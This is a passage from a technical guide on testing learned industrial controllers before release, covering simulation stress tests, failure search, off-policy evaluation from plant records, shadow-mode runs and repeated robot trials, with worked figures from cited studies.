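[J_sim(baseline) − J_sim(agent)] − [J_real(baseline) − J_real(agent)]

If the twin overstates the baseline's cost and the agent's cost by the same amount, the error cancels out when the two are compared. If it overstates the baseline's cost and understates the agent's, the two errors add up.

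### Normal operation

The first runs should cover ordinary operation, with loads and weather the agent did not encounter in training. Both controllers should start from the same state and run under the same conditions, as they did in the Darmstadt simulations, so that any difference in their results cannot be due to one of them having a milder week.

Results need checking in detail as well as on average. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained for an occupied house in Madrid. Every 30 minutes, the agent set the heat pump's water temperature and the valve for each heating circuit. In a simulated winter, temperatures mostly stayed within the comfort band, but one bedroom was up to 2 °C below its lower limit in the coldest months. The live trial ran from 24 March to 5 April, too late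 in the season to show whether the real bedroom would get cold.

### Noise, delay, faults and drift

The next runs add the problems that a plant will eventually have. The examples on the right are for a chiller agent.

| Disturbance | How to simulate it | Illustrative test |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | Add a random error to each reading | Errors of about 0.5 °F in supply temperature |
| Sensor bias | Add the same error to every reading | Supply sensor reads 2 °F low |
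| Delay | Give the agent old readings, or hold back its commands | Delays of 1, 5 and 15 minutes |
| Lost signal | Repeat the last value | Load reading frozen for 30 minutes |
| Equipment fault | Remove or weaken a component during the run | One chiller trips at peak load |
| Drift | Change a parameter slowly | Heat exchangers lose 10% of their capacity over a summer |

The agent should receive the corrupted reading, but the test software should score the run on the true simulated value. Otherwise, a sensor that reads 2 °F low would hide any breach of the temperature limit that it causes. Bias also needs its own test, because averaging readings reduces random noise but does not reduce a constant error. *Towards Transferable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies with high Post-Deployment Performance* (Cubides-Herrera, Amaya and Duchon, 2025) reports that controllers trained in idealised power-grid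 simulators fail on real networks. It lists neglected battery losses and noisy or biased charge sensors among the causes.

Testers should base the size of each simulated disturbance on the real equipment. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes such a test of a learned controller before it ran on a fusion device. Under ideal conditions, the controller kept the simulated plasma's radius within 5 mm and its height within 1 mm of their targets. When the researchers added realistic measurement noise of 2 cm and a delay of 2 ms, the plasma oscillated moderately in the vertical direction but stayed within safe limits. This shows that the controller can handle that combination of noise and delay, but to find the safety margin, a tester would need to keep raising both until the controller failed.

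Each scenario also needs many runs because disturbances are random. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) describes a controller for a small wheeled robot that was designed using a model without randomness. In 1,000 runs from one starting position in a more detailed simulator, the robot collided 44 times. At that rate, a tester who ran the scenario ten times would have a 64% chance of seeing no collision, and would need 67 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

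A simulated fault can only involve something the model contains. Manjavacas and colleagues tested their agent on a generic house model with leakier walls, worse windows and aged materials. Average comfort violations stayed near 0.1 °C in most cases and reached about 0.5 °C in the worst, and energy use rose. The real house then caused different problems. Two expected readings did not exist, so the team had to retrain the agent. Showers taken with the bathroom door open changed the humidity in ways the team had to extend the model to reproduce. Lost Wi-Fi could delay a valve command until the next decision half an hour later, and sunshine overheated rooms whose valves were already shut. Manjavacas and colleagues add that occupants can disrupt the agent's control by changing the setpoint repeatedly when the slow floor does not respond at once, although in this trial they mostly left their comfort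 ranges alone. Before choosing simulated faults, it helps to walk through the installation with the people who maintain it and trace each signal from the sensor to the valve.

### Random, grid and adaptive failure search

A chiller agent might fail only when the load is high, a sensor reads low and a pump trips within the same hour. Finding such combinations requires a systematic search, and the search needs a score that shows how close each run came to failing. For a limit of 45 °F that the water may exceed for up to 15 minutes, the score could be

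ρ = min over *t* of [max over *s* from *t* to *t* + 15 min of (45 − T(s))]

The score for a run is based on the best moment in each 15-minute window, and the worst window sets the final value. The score is negative only if the water stays above 45 °F for a whole window. A run that scores 0.3 passes but comes closer to failing than one that scores 4, so conditions similar to those in the first run are worth trying next. Researchers call this search for failures falsification and often write the requirement in signal temporal logic, a formal language for limits that involve time.

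| Method | How the tester chooses the next run | Where it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Draw conditions at random | Failures are fairly common, or the team wants a failure rate | Misses rare failures |
| Grid | Try every combination of a few fixed levels | Only two or three conditions matter | Runs multiply with each condition; failures can lie between levels |
| Adaptive | Use earlier scores to move towards failure | Failures are rare and each run is slow | Failures found give no failure rate; the search can settle on one weak spot |

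With ten levels for each condition, a grid needs 100 runs for two conditions and a million for six. The number of runs that random search needs depends on the share of combinations that cause failure, not on the number of conditions. If that share is 1%, 300 random runs have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure, which is the 3/n bound again. If it is one in 100,000, the same chance requires 300,000 runs. *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) estimates this share from random simulations and uses it to measure how difficult a search problem is. A team can do the same with a few hundred runs before deciding whether it needs a more elaborate method.

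Adaptive methods differ in how they pick the next run. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) lists fast approximate models of the plant, Bayesian optimisation and tree search. The paper adds a language model that reads earlier results and proposes new conditions. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (Elimelech, Lahijanian and colleagues, 2024) uses path-planning methods from robotics, which found failures with fewer tests than trying inputs one after another. This method needs no access to the controller's internals, so an owner could use it on a vendor's agent.

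An engineer should check that each failure is physically possible, because the search may have found a fault in the simulator rather than in the agent. If 30 of 200 adaptive runs fail, that does not mean the agent will fail 15% of the time in service, because the search deliberately selects dangerous conditions. To estimate the failure rate in service, the team needs a separate set of random runs in which each condition occurs as often as it does in the plant. A search that finds no failures is weak evidence that the agent has none, unless the same search can find faults that the team has planted.

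### Hardware-in-the-loop tests

In the runs described so far, the agent and the plant are both software. In *PLCWorld* (2026), a benchmark for control programs written by language models, the program reads the simulated inputs and calculates its outputs once per scan, the repeating cycle of a PLC. The simulated plant then advances by one scan interval and supplies the next inputs. Timers follow simulated time, so a program that takes 300 ms of real time to complete a 100 ms scan would still appear to be on schedule.

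A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the real control computer and simulates only the plant. *Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes such a test of a model predictive controller. A Siemens PLC ran the controller while a PC simulated the plant, and the two exchanged values over OPC UA, a common industrial protocol. Calculation times and communication delays therefore affected the simulated plant. The engineers spread each calculation over several PLC cycles so that it did not hold up the PLC's other tasks, and a software-only test could not show whether this works.

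The method also suits agents that act through existing control units. *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained an agent to adjust an engine's air-mass setpoint on a rig with a real engine control unit, whose control strategy stayed active. The engineers chose the rig because it was a compromise between cost, ease of finding faults and similarity to the vehicle, and because unexpected behaviour on it was safe.

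For a plant agent, the rig should use the same PLC model, software version and network equipment as the site. Testers can then unplug a cable, restart the agent's server or send a value in the wrong units, and check that the fallback takes over. These tests normally run in real time, so a 90-day scenario takes 90 days. It therefore makes sense to run long scenarios in software and use the rig for short ones that involve timing and communication. The rig uses the same plant model as the software simulation, so it cannot reduce errors in the simulated process.

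### The Darmstadt heating network

Lademann and colleagues provide a rare comparison of an industrial agent's results in a twin and on the real system. The agent controlled a heating network with a gas boiler and two combined heat and power units, which burn gas to produce heat and electricity. The network also had a storage tank that the agent could charge or discharge and a buffer tank between the heat producers and the consumers. The target temperature was 70 °C during production and 55 °C when only the building needed heat. Every three minutes, the agent chose one of three settings for each of the two units, the boiler and the storage tank, which makes 81 combinations. Its reward combined operating cost with penalties for low temperatures, frequent starts and short running times.

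The twin looked reasonably accurate. Over two days, its total electricity was within 6% of the measured value and its total gas within 5%. The errors were larger in Lademann, Clement and colleagues' *Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, at 13.3% for electricity and 11.6% for gas over 24 hours under the conventional controller. But the agent's results on the real network were very different from its results in the twin.

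| Measure | Rules, simulated (90 days) | Agent, simulated (90 days) | Rules, real (3 days) | Agent, real (3 days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Running time of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
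| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In the twin, the agent cut costs by 18% and kept the water slightly closer to its target than the rules did. On the real network it cost 4% more than the rules, and its temperature shortfall was three times as large. It remained ahead only on CO₂ emissions. Releasing the agent on the simulated results alone would have been a false-go under any criteria that required lower costs or an equally reliable heat supply.

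The rule-based controller cost 0.5 ct less to operate in reality than in the twin, and the agent cost 1.4 ct more, so the agent's simulated advantage of 1.6 ct became a disadvantage of 0.3 ct. The agent's energy efficiency was almost exactly as simulated, but the rule-based controller's was five percentage points higher than in the twin. A twin can therefore favour an agent just by underrating the baseline, and a team can check for this error before trying the agent on the plant.

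Some of these differences may arise because the 90 simulated days and the three real ones had different loads and electricity prices. A fairer check would rerun the twin over the same three days, with the measured loads, prices and starting temperatures. The project has published its simulated and real runs of the agent and two other advanced controllers, along with 16 months of load and price data, so other researchers could attempt this check.

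The energy check was also unlikely to detect the temperature problem. Suppose the buffer tank holds five cubic metres and the factory uses 50 kW of heat on average. Cooling the tank by 2.4 K, the difference between the two real shortfalls, removes about 14 kWh. The factory uses 3,600 kWh in three days, so this would change a total-energy comparison by about 0.4%. If a release criterion concerns a temperature, the twin therefore has to pass a test on that temperature.

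The real runs also have weaknesses. The team controlled the heat demand, the factory's electricity use and the production schedule, but not the tanks' starting temperatures. Lademann and colleagues consider the results comparable because most of the measures are averages or ratios, but dividing the cost by the energy supplied does not account for heat already in storage. A ten-cubic-metre tank that starts 20 K warmer holds an extra 230 kWh, or about 6% of the heat demand in the example above. A difference of that size could reverse the 4% cost result. Correcting for it is difficult because the water forms layers and each tank has only three temperature sensors.

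The temperature result is harder to explain in this way. If the shortfall is an average over time, an extra 2.4 K over 72 hours equals being 20 K below target for almost nine hours, which would require a very cold start and a slow recovery. Each controller was run only once, so the variation between runs is unknown. The evidence that the agent kept the water colder is still fairly strong, but the evidence that it cost more is weak. The missing 18% saving is a clearer failure than either, although a three-day test cannot rule out a saving under other conditions.

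In both simulation and the live trial, the agent kept switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never used the second heat and power unit. This kept the system stable but did little to exploit changing electricity prices. Lademann and colleagues suggest that the agent lacked forecasts, its reward was badly weighted, and its training undervalued later savings. An engineer who looked at the simulated actions as well as the scores could have questioned the idle unit before the live trial.

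### How DEPLOY-RL reaches a release decision

Jang and colleagues' method turns simulated failures into a decision about release. It starts with a deployment contract, which specifies how often different operating conditions occur, the highest acceptable failure probability (5% by default), a statistical error level α (10%), and the fallback. In their tests, 70% of the contract's conditions were normal and 30% were stressful.

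Each simulated run receives a score of

f = 1 − (0.5 × violation rate + 0.3 × tail risk + 0.2 × recovery time as a share of the run)

where tail risk measures how bad the worst outcomes are. A run fails if its score is below 0.8. A quick recovery can therefore offset more frequent violations, a trade-off that separate pass-or-fail limits would prevent.

The method then searches for the boundary between passing and failing conditions. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the runs so far to predict the score μ(x) under untested conditions *x*, along with the uncertainty σ(x). The next run is the one with the highest value of

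−|μ(x) − 0.8| + β·σ(x) + γ·w(x)

The first term favours conditions near the boundary and the second favours poorly explored ones. The third, *w*, is larger for conditions that are common under the contract, so the search spends less time on failures the plant will rarely encounter. A neural network then predicts the policy's risk, p̂, from a summary of the search.

Because p̂ may be too low, Jang and colleagues add a margin using conformal prediction, which sets the margin from a predictor's errors on known cases. They trained about 500 other policies and ran each of them under fresh conditions drawn from the contract. A policy counts as unsafe if it fails in more than 5% of those runs. The error is zero for a safe policy and 1 − p̂ for an unsafe one, so only underestimated risk counts. Of the 500 errors in ascending order, the 451st is the margin *q*. The decision is then:

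- release the policy if p̂ + q is at most 5%
- refuse it if p̂ alone is above 5%
- otherwise abstain, and leave the fallback in control.

The guarantee assumes that the new policy is exchangeable with the 500, meaning that it could equally well have been any one of them. Its error then has at most a 10% chance of exceeding *q*. The rule can release an unsafe policy only if p̂ is at most 0.05 − *q*, and in that case the policy's error is at least 0.95 + *q*, which is greater than *q*. The chance of releasing an unsafe policy is therefore at most 10%.

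The tests used the papermaking twin and the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant. Of the policies that DEPLOY-RL released, 4.4% were unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best alternative in the main comparison, a method that used several neural networks together. DEPLOY-RL decided whether to release or refuse 88.6% of policies, compared with 79.8% for the alternative. A second comparison, with every method set to decide on 85% of policies, included a closer alternative that also searched near the boundary but did not use the contract. It had a false-go rate of 7.2% and needed 185 simulated runs per policy, compared with 4.8% and 152 runs for DEPLOY-RL.

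### What the 10% guarantee covers

The 10% limit applies to the joint event that a policy is both released and unsafe. An owner who has just released an agent needs a different figure, the chance that a released policy is unsafe, which can be as high as

10% / (share of policies released)

If the rule releases half of all policies, up to 20% of those could be unsafe. If it releases one in five, the limit rises to 50%, and if it releases one in ten, the guarantee sets no limit. The 88.6% coverage doesn't measure the safety of released policies alone because it includes refusals. The measured 4.4% refers to released policies, but it is a test result and not part of the guarantee.

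The margin also depends heavily on the calibration policies. The rule can release a policy only if *q* is at most 0.05, so at most 49 of the 500 errors may exceed 0.05. This condition holds automatically if fewer than 50 of the calibration policies are unsafe, but releasing every policy would then roughly satisfy the 10% limit too. If 200 are unsafe, the network must give at least 151 of them a predicted risk of 0.95 or more. Accurate estimates of the failure rate would not meet this requirement, because a policy that fails in 10% of runs would receive 0.10 and have an error of 0.90. The predicted risk therefore has to measure the network's confidence that a policy is unsafe, even though the rule compares it with a 5% failure rate. A reviewer should ask for *q* and the number of unsafe calibration policies.

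Exchangeability is hard to achieve in an ordinary project. Jang and colleagues generated their calibration policies by combining 18 training configurations with 28 random starting points. A developer normally trains many policies, keeps the one with the best simulated score and then adjusts it. That policy is no longer typical of the group, and it may have scored best because it exploits an error in the twin. A vendor's agent trained by a different method would not be exchangeable with the group either.

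The contract also has to match the plant. When the simulated conditions differed from the contract by 10%, the false-go rate rose from 4.4% to 7.2%. At a 30% difference it reached 19.4%, which regular recalibration reduced to 9.2%. The researchers simulated these shifts, so they could still label every policy correctly. A twin that is wrong about the plant gives wrong labels, and extra calibration runs in the same twin repeat the error. In its twin, the Darmstadt agent had a smaller temperature shortfall than the rules, so it could easily have passed certification based on that twin. Jang and colleagues describe their method as one gate in the process and recommend combining it with checks on the twin and a period in shadow mode.

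## Testing on plant records and in shadow mode

Plant records and live plant data contain no simulator error, because the real plant produced them. However, they show what happened under the baseline controller, so a team has to work out how much it can infer from them about an agent that would have acted differently.

### Replaying the records

The simplest test is to feed logged measurements to the agent in time order and examine its decisions. The agent should run on the same software it will use in service. *From Data to Valves* (Ali, Rehman and colleagues, 2026) describes a learned controller for hotel air conditioning that chooses a chilled-water valve position for each unit every five minutes. The replay converts old records into the format of live requests and calls the same code that handles those requests, so it tests the data handling as well as the policy. One replay covered sixty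 days of records in two and a half days and exposed a serious fault in an early version of the nightly training. The policy's valve positions had drifted 49 to 90 percentage points away from those of the existing controller.

A replay like this shows what the agent would decide but not how the plant would respond.

### Off-policy evaluation

Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would perform from records made under another policy. Its basic method gives each record a weight. If record *i* contains the conditions *xᵢ*, the action *aᵢ* and the result *rᵢ*, the weight is the probability that the new policy π would take that action, divided by the probability that the old policy π_b would:

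wᵢ = π(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_b(aᵢ | xᵢ)

The importance-weighted estimate of the new policy's average result is

Ĵ = (1/n) Σ wᵢ rᵢ

Suppose the old controller picked setpoint B at random in 5% of 1,000 decisions and setpoint A in the rest, and the new policy always picks B. The roughly 50 records of B each get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, and the records of A get zero. The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is therefore about 50. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) tests whether this number can rank estimates in advance by how risky they are to trust.

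If B happened to appear 60 times and used 100 kWh each time, the formula would give 120 kWh. Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by *n* corrects this but introduces a small bias. With 50 records and a standard deviation of 10 kWh, the 95% interval is about ±2.8 kWh, so a 3% saving would be barely detectable.

If the old controller never chose B, the records contain no evidence of how B performs. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) points out that every weight is then zero, and so is the estimate. When the result being estimated is energy use, a zero is also misleading because it looks as if B uses no energy.

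The example works only because the old controller chose B by chance. Bloor and colleagues note that most industrial controllers are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same conditions. If a rule selects B in the hottest 5% of hours, B's probability is 100% in those hours and zero in all others. Giving those records a weight of 20 would treat energy use in hot weather as typical of the whole year. Operators' choices cause a similar problem when the records omit the reasons for them, such as a noisy pump.

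*Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) finds that existing methods are severely ineffective on fully deterministic records. Its solution relies on the randomness of users' clicks, which has no obvious equivalent in a chiller plant. A plant owner can instead add small random changes to the existing setpoints, within safe limits, and log the probability of each choice. Rawat describes production systems that log such probabilities. The changes can't be too rare, because a choice made once in 1,000 decisions gets a weight of 1,000, so one unusual result can dominate the estimate. The records must also be recent, because old ones don't describe the plant after its equipment has worn.

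### Sequences of decisions

A day's energy use depends on a series of decisions, so the weights multiply:

w = ∏ π(aₜ | xₜ) / π_b(aₜ | xₜ)

An agent that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If the old controller had a 99% chance of taking the new policy's action at each step, only one recorded day in 18 would match the new policy throughout. At 90%, about one day in 15 trillion would match. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang and Li, 2015) warns that the variance of an estimate of a new policy's value from recorded data easily grows exponentially with the number of steps.

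Weighting each step's result only by the decisions up to that step helps, because later decisions cannot affect it. A team can also evaluate shorter sequences. Three decisions cover 15 minutes, which may be enough for a change in pump flow but not for a storage tank that takes hours to empty.

### Model-based and doubly robust estimates

A direct model-based estimate avoids the weights. Engineers use the records to fit a model that predicts the result of each action, then apply it to the new policy's actions. The estimate has low variance because it uses all the records. But the model has to extrapolate wherever the old controller rarely or never took the new policy's action, and Jiang and Li note that the resulting bias is generally hard to measure from the data.

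A doubly robust estimate starts from the model and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision, each record contributes

r̂(xᵢ, π) + wᵢ [rᵢ − r̂(xᵢ, aᵢ)]

where r̂ is the model's prediction. If the model predicts 96 kWh for setpoint B, but the 50 records of B average 2 kWh more than predicted, the corrected estimate is 98 kWh. The method is called doubly robust because the estimate is sound, given enough data, if either the model or the weights are right. If the old controller never chose B, the weights are zero and the estimate is simply the model's 96 kWh, with no correction.

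All these methods need records that were not used to train the policy. A policy trained on last year's data has adapted to that year's chance events, so testing it on the same data makes it look better than it is.

### High-confidence bounds

Deciding whether to release an agent requires a figure that its performance is unlikely to fall below. *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) calculated such bounds for a simulated car that had to climb a hill, using 100,000 runs of 20 decisions with scores between 0 and 1. The weighted results averaged 0.191, but the largest was 316 and the largest possible was over a billion. A standard bound that depends on the largest possible value put the policy's score above −5.8 million, which is useless because the score cannot be negative.

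Their method cuts every weighted result above a cap *c* down to *c*. This can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average also holds for the true one. If Ȳ is the capped average and *V* its sample variance, then with confidence 1 − δ

J ≥ Ȳ − √(2V ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

A low cap leaves some real performance out of the estimate, while a high one makes the last term large. The researchers used a twentieth of the runs to choose the cap and the rest to calculate the bound, which came to 0.154 at 95% confidence. The method needs a score that is never negative and for which higher is better. With such a score, actions missing from the records lower the estimate, so the bound remains valid. Energy use would first have to be converted, for example into energy saved relative to the highest possible use.

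Even with this improvement, the method needs a great deal of data. In a simulation of online advertising, again with 20 decisions per sequence, the new policy was 12% better than the old one, but showing with 95% confidence that it was any better took two million sequences. The website behind the simulation had hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. A plant that makes a decision every five minutes produces about 14 such sequences a day, so it would need about 380 years to collect two million.

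*High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, turns the bound into a release rule. The user sets a minimum performance and a probability δ, and the method has at most a δ chance of returning a policy that performs below the minimum. *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) needs far less data. It combines learned models with bootstrapping, which repeats an estimate on many random resamples of the records to see how much it varies. Its bounds are approximate, and resampling cannot show the effect of an action that no record contains.

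Industrial researchers have recently been cautious about these methods. Bloor and colleagues conclude that off-policy evaluation needs further development before process plants can rely on it. Ali and colleagues score each new version of their hotel controller with fitted Q evaluation, which learns from the records to predict a policy's long-run reward without a model of the plant. They treat the result as "directional only". They also compare the returns that the agent's network predicts for recorded actions with the returns that followed, and disregard the network's value estimates if the average error is above a fixed limit.

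### A model that ignored its actions

The cooling project run by Google and Trane shows how a model can predict well and still be useless for choosing actions. Luo and colleagues had records from operation under the old rules, which kept many settings the same. The model learned to predict energy use from conditions such as weather and load, often without using the settings at all. Its predictions were accurate on the records because the settings hardly varied there. But the agent chose its actions by comparing the model's predictions for different settings, and these were identical whenever the model didn't use the settings.

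The engineers exposed the fault with sensitivity tests. They took a recorded situation, changed one action, held every other input fixed, and compared the predicted change with the one they expected. For example, running two chillers instead of one should increase energy use at a load of 200 tons and reduce it at 800 tons. Another test raised and lowered a 42 °F chiller setpoint by half a degree. The expected changes came from cooling experts and from comparing records made under similar conditions.

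The engineers eventually had a few dozen such relationships. They divided the model's error on each by a typical size for that relationship and averaged the results into one score, which became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. An average can hide one badly wrong relationship, so a reviewer should also look at the individual tests, especially those for actions that affect safety limits. Because the tests change one action at a time, they also give little information about the effects of changing several actions together.

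The engineers reduced the model's inputs from 176 available measurements to 50, and gave different predictions different sets of inputs, to make the model respond to the agent's actions. They accepted that this sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error. The model still failed to learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected energy use. They then trained it only on data from the agent's own period of control, where the settings varied more, and discarded about ten times as much data from the old rules. Engineers do not have such varied data before an agent's first live run unless someone has deliberately varied the old controller's settings.

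A model can also get the direction of an effect wrong. In hotel records, valves are often open when rooms are hot, because the controller opens them to cool the rooms. Ali and colleagues found that their first model, which looked up similar past situations, sometimes reproduced this pattern instead of the valve's cooling effect. At one hotel, the model predicted that opening the valve would reduce energy use on 26 of 45 units, although energy use rose with valve opening in the raw data. The team later abandoned this model.

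### A year of cooling records from Frontier

*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (Jadhav and Liu, 2026) used a direct model to estimate possible savings at the Frontier supercomputer, based on records of 49,869 ten-minute intervals in 2023. The model predicted the power used by cooling and other supporting equipment, with an average error of 0.026 MW, or about 4%, on test data. For each interval, a search tried slightly warmer supply water and slightly lower flows.

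| Which savings count | Estimated saving in the year |
|---|---|
| All adjustments within the physical limits | 126.8 MWh |
| The same, but no more in any interval than the power used above the model's prediction | 82.1 MWh |
| Only adjustments that stay close to past conditions, exceed a minimum saving and avoid rapid switching | 13.4 MWh |

Jadhav and Liu call 82.1 MWh a practical upper bound and 13.4 MWh a defensible lower bound, or about 1.6% and 0.3% of the roughly 5,000 MWh that the equipment used. If every prediction were wrong in the same direction, they estimate that the model error could be about 13 MWh, about as large as the lower bound.

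The 13 MWh figure does not follow from the paper's numbers. An error of 0.026 MW over 8,312 hours comes to about 216 MWh, more than any of the estimated savings. The 216 MWh figure is a worst case, because the errors average almost zero and mostly cancel in a yearly total.

The study's savings formula prevents that cancellation. It subtracts the predicted power under the new settings from the measured power under the old ones, and counts negative results as zero. If the plant used 30 kW more than predicted in an interval, the formula gives a saving of 30 kW even when no setting changes. Over the year, the model's ordinary errors would produce about 86 MWh of such apparent savings, almost exactly the 85.2 MWh reported as excess energy use. The 82.1 MWh may therefore contain little real saving. The 13.4 MWh isn't a true lower bound, because it uses the same formula and keeps intervals where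 the apparent saving was large. Subtracting the predicted power under the new settings from the predicted power under the old ones would remove this error.

The search also kept the return water temperature fixed when it warmed the supply water, although in a real plant the return water would warm too. Keeping it fixed makes the system appear to remove less heat, so the model tends to predict lower power use.

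### Setting up a shadow run

In shadow mode the agent works with live data, which can expose problems that a replay hides. For example, a flow reading taken at 14:00 may reach the agent at 14:03, while the plant's database stores it under 14:00. In a replay, the agent would have the reading for its 14:00 decision, but in live operation it would not. The log should therefore record when each measurement was taken, when it arrived and when the agent made its decision, as well as the inputs, the policy version and what the baseline controller did.

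The log should also record the agent's decision both before and after any safety limits are applied. Ali and colleagues' controller can move a valve by at most 10 percentage points per step from its last actual position. In shadow mode, the existing controller sets that position. If the existing controller holds the valve at 40% and the agent chooses 100% at every step, a log of only the limited decisions shows 50% each time, which looks like a mild disagreement. With the agent in control, the valve would be fully open after six steps, or half an hour.

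Before a shadow run starts, engineers should confirm that the agent cannot send commands to the equipment. Ali and colleagues checked two independent blocks and found no command from the agent in the building's system. Their shadow run began on 19 September 2026 and covers 104 units in one hotel. Each round of decisions took less than 0.2 seconds, and the cycle is five minutes long.

The early results revealed three problems before the agent controlled anything. Fans were off in 23% of the fan-coil units' cycles, although the records used earlier had shown them as always on. The agent had not been trained on this type of unit and tended to switch the valve between extremes. A broken meter also made it impossible to calculate energy use.

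### Reviewing disagreements

Ali and colleagues report the median and 90th percentile of the difference in valve position between the agent and the existing controller, and the share of decisions in which the two are within 10 percentage points. A large difference is not necessarily a fault, since an agent that always matches the existing controller cannot improve on it. They therefore also count how many of the differences of at least 5 points are in the physically right direction, such as opening the valve further when a room is too warm.

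That check needs expert judgement when an action has several effects. Luo and colleagues' agent often chose colder condenser water than the old rules. This made the cooling towers use more power and the chillers use less, and total power tended to be lower. A reviewer who looked only at the towers would have rejected a good decision.

Reviewers should count episodes as well as decisions, because one three-hour disagreement produces 36 log entries. They can examine every large disagreement and a random sample of the small ones. Hiding which controller made each choice helps keep operators from favouring the familiar one. For each case, they record which choice was better and why, or that faulty data caused the difference.

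Imubit, a supplier of learned process controllers, describes a similar review in which operators compare the agent's proposed moves with their own and question its logic. In this review, which the company calls advisory mode, the controller writes no setpoints. If operators follow the proposals, the run is no longer a shadow test, because the agent is influencing the plant.

In shadow mode, software can check exactly whether the agent's proposed actions stay within their limits. It can only predict whether outcomes would breach theirs, because the plant does not carry out the agent's actions. Engineers should apply the same checks to the baseline, which may also break some of the limits.

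### Length and exit criteria

The team should set the exit criteria before the run. The entries below are examples for a chiller agent.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Illustrative criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Late or missing decisions | Share of five-minute steps with no decision within one minute | Below 0.1%, with a known cause for each |
| Action limits | Breaches before and after the software corrects the command | Below 1% before; none after |
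| Outcome limits | Breaches predicted for each controller's actions | No more for the agent than for the baseline |
| Disagreements | Episodes in which a setpoint differs by more than 2 °F | Experts have reviewed all of them and found none dangerous |
| Coverage | Hours spent in each band of load and weather | At least 50 hours in every band allowed at the next stage |

A four-week run with a decision every five minutes produces 8,064 decisions. If none is late, the 3/n rule puts the rate of late decisions below about 0.04%, provided delays are independent. But a run in April does not test the agent on August loads, so the team can extend the run or restrict the next stage to the conditions that occurred during it.

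Ali and colleagues set criteria in advance for a four-week test of the version of their agent that learns every night. Its median difference from the earlier version must be at most 5 percentage points, fewer than 10% of its decisions may be at the extremes, and the software must log no errors. The controller's automatic rule for leaving shadow mode is much weaker, requiring only five hours and a predicted violation rate below 40%, although a separate setting must also permit commands to the equipment. Five hours include only 60 decisions and may not cover the night or the afternoon peak, so this rule should not replace a release decision.

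### States the agent never reaches

In shadow mode the old controller runs the plant, so the plant never reaches the states that the agent would create. For example, an agent might be set to discharge a heat storage tank from 06:00 to 09:00, while the existing rules keep the tank full. At every step the agent reads a full tank and chooses to discharge it, so the log records 36 reasonable decisions. If the agent were in control, the tank might be empty by 08:00, but the log will contain no decision for an empty tank, however long the run lasts under the existing rules.

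Plant records have the same limitation. Zhang and colleagues note that records from routine, rule-based control of data centres cover few states and actions, while a learned policy may produce a very different distribution of states. The difference can grow over time because each action the agent takes changes the conditions for the next.

The difference between recorded states and those a policy reaches when in control does not always matter. *Demonstration Calibrated Port-Hamiltonian Retuning for Manipulation Policies* (2026) describes a method that runs a robot policy on recorded demonstrations, without moving the robot, to calculate one tuning value for its controller. When the researchers recalculated the value from five episodes per task with the policy in control, it changed by no more than 0.05. This result may not carry over to an energy-saving agent, because a policy that imitates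 demonstrations stays close to their states when it works well, while an energy-saving agent is supposed to depart from the old controller's behaviour. Engineers can make the same check in a plant once the agent has controlled it for a short time, by comparing disagreement and predicted breaches with their values in shadow mode.

Before then, engineers can start a digital twin from logged states and simulate the agent's next few hours, but this reintroduces the simulator's errors. They can also look for long periods in which both controllers chose the same actions, because the measured results then apply to the agent too. However, these periods give no evidence about the decisions that would make the agent better or worse than the existing controller. Ali and colleagues therefore claim only that their tests can show an agent is fit to take control. They leave the question of whether it outperforms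 the existing controller to a trial in which it operates the valves.

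## Repeated trials of robots and language-model agents

A robot arm that loads circuit boards and a language-model agent that investigates alarms both work through separate tasks. Either can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the attempts look identical, so testers run each task many times to estimate a success rate. The main difficulty with robots is the time this takes, because a person usually has to reset the scene after every trial. Language-model agents are easier to rerun, but checking whether they have actually done the job takes more work.

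### Defining success for a robot

In the earlier example of a robot that seats circuit boards in a test fixture, a trial could count as a success if the board is fully seated and undamaged within 40 seconds and nobody has touched the robot or the board.

The time limit on each run can decide the result of a robot trial. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), the LBM team at Toyota Research Institute tested large behaviour models (LBMs), which are robot policies pretrained on many tasks. On one task, turning a mug the right way up, the real robot succeeded more often than the simulated one. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, whereas a person decided when to end each real run. When the team applied the simulator's time limit to the real runs, the real robot's success rate fell to a similarly low level.

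The team also scored milestones with yes/no questions, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Milestones show where a policy fails and distinguish a robot that nearly succeeds from one that does nothing. They don't replace the success rate in a release criterion, because a robot that only half-seats a board has still failed the task.

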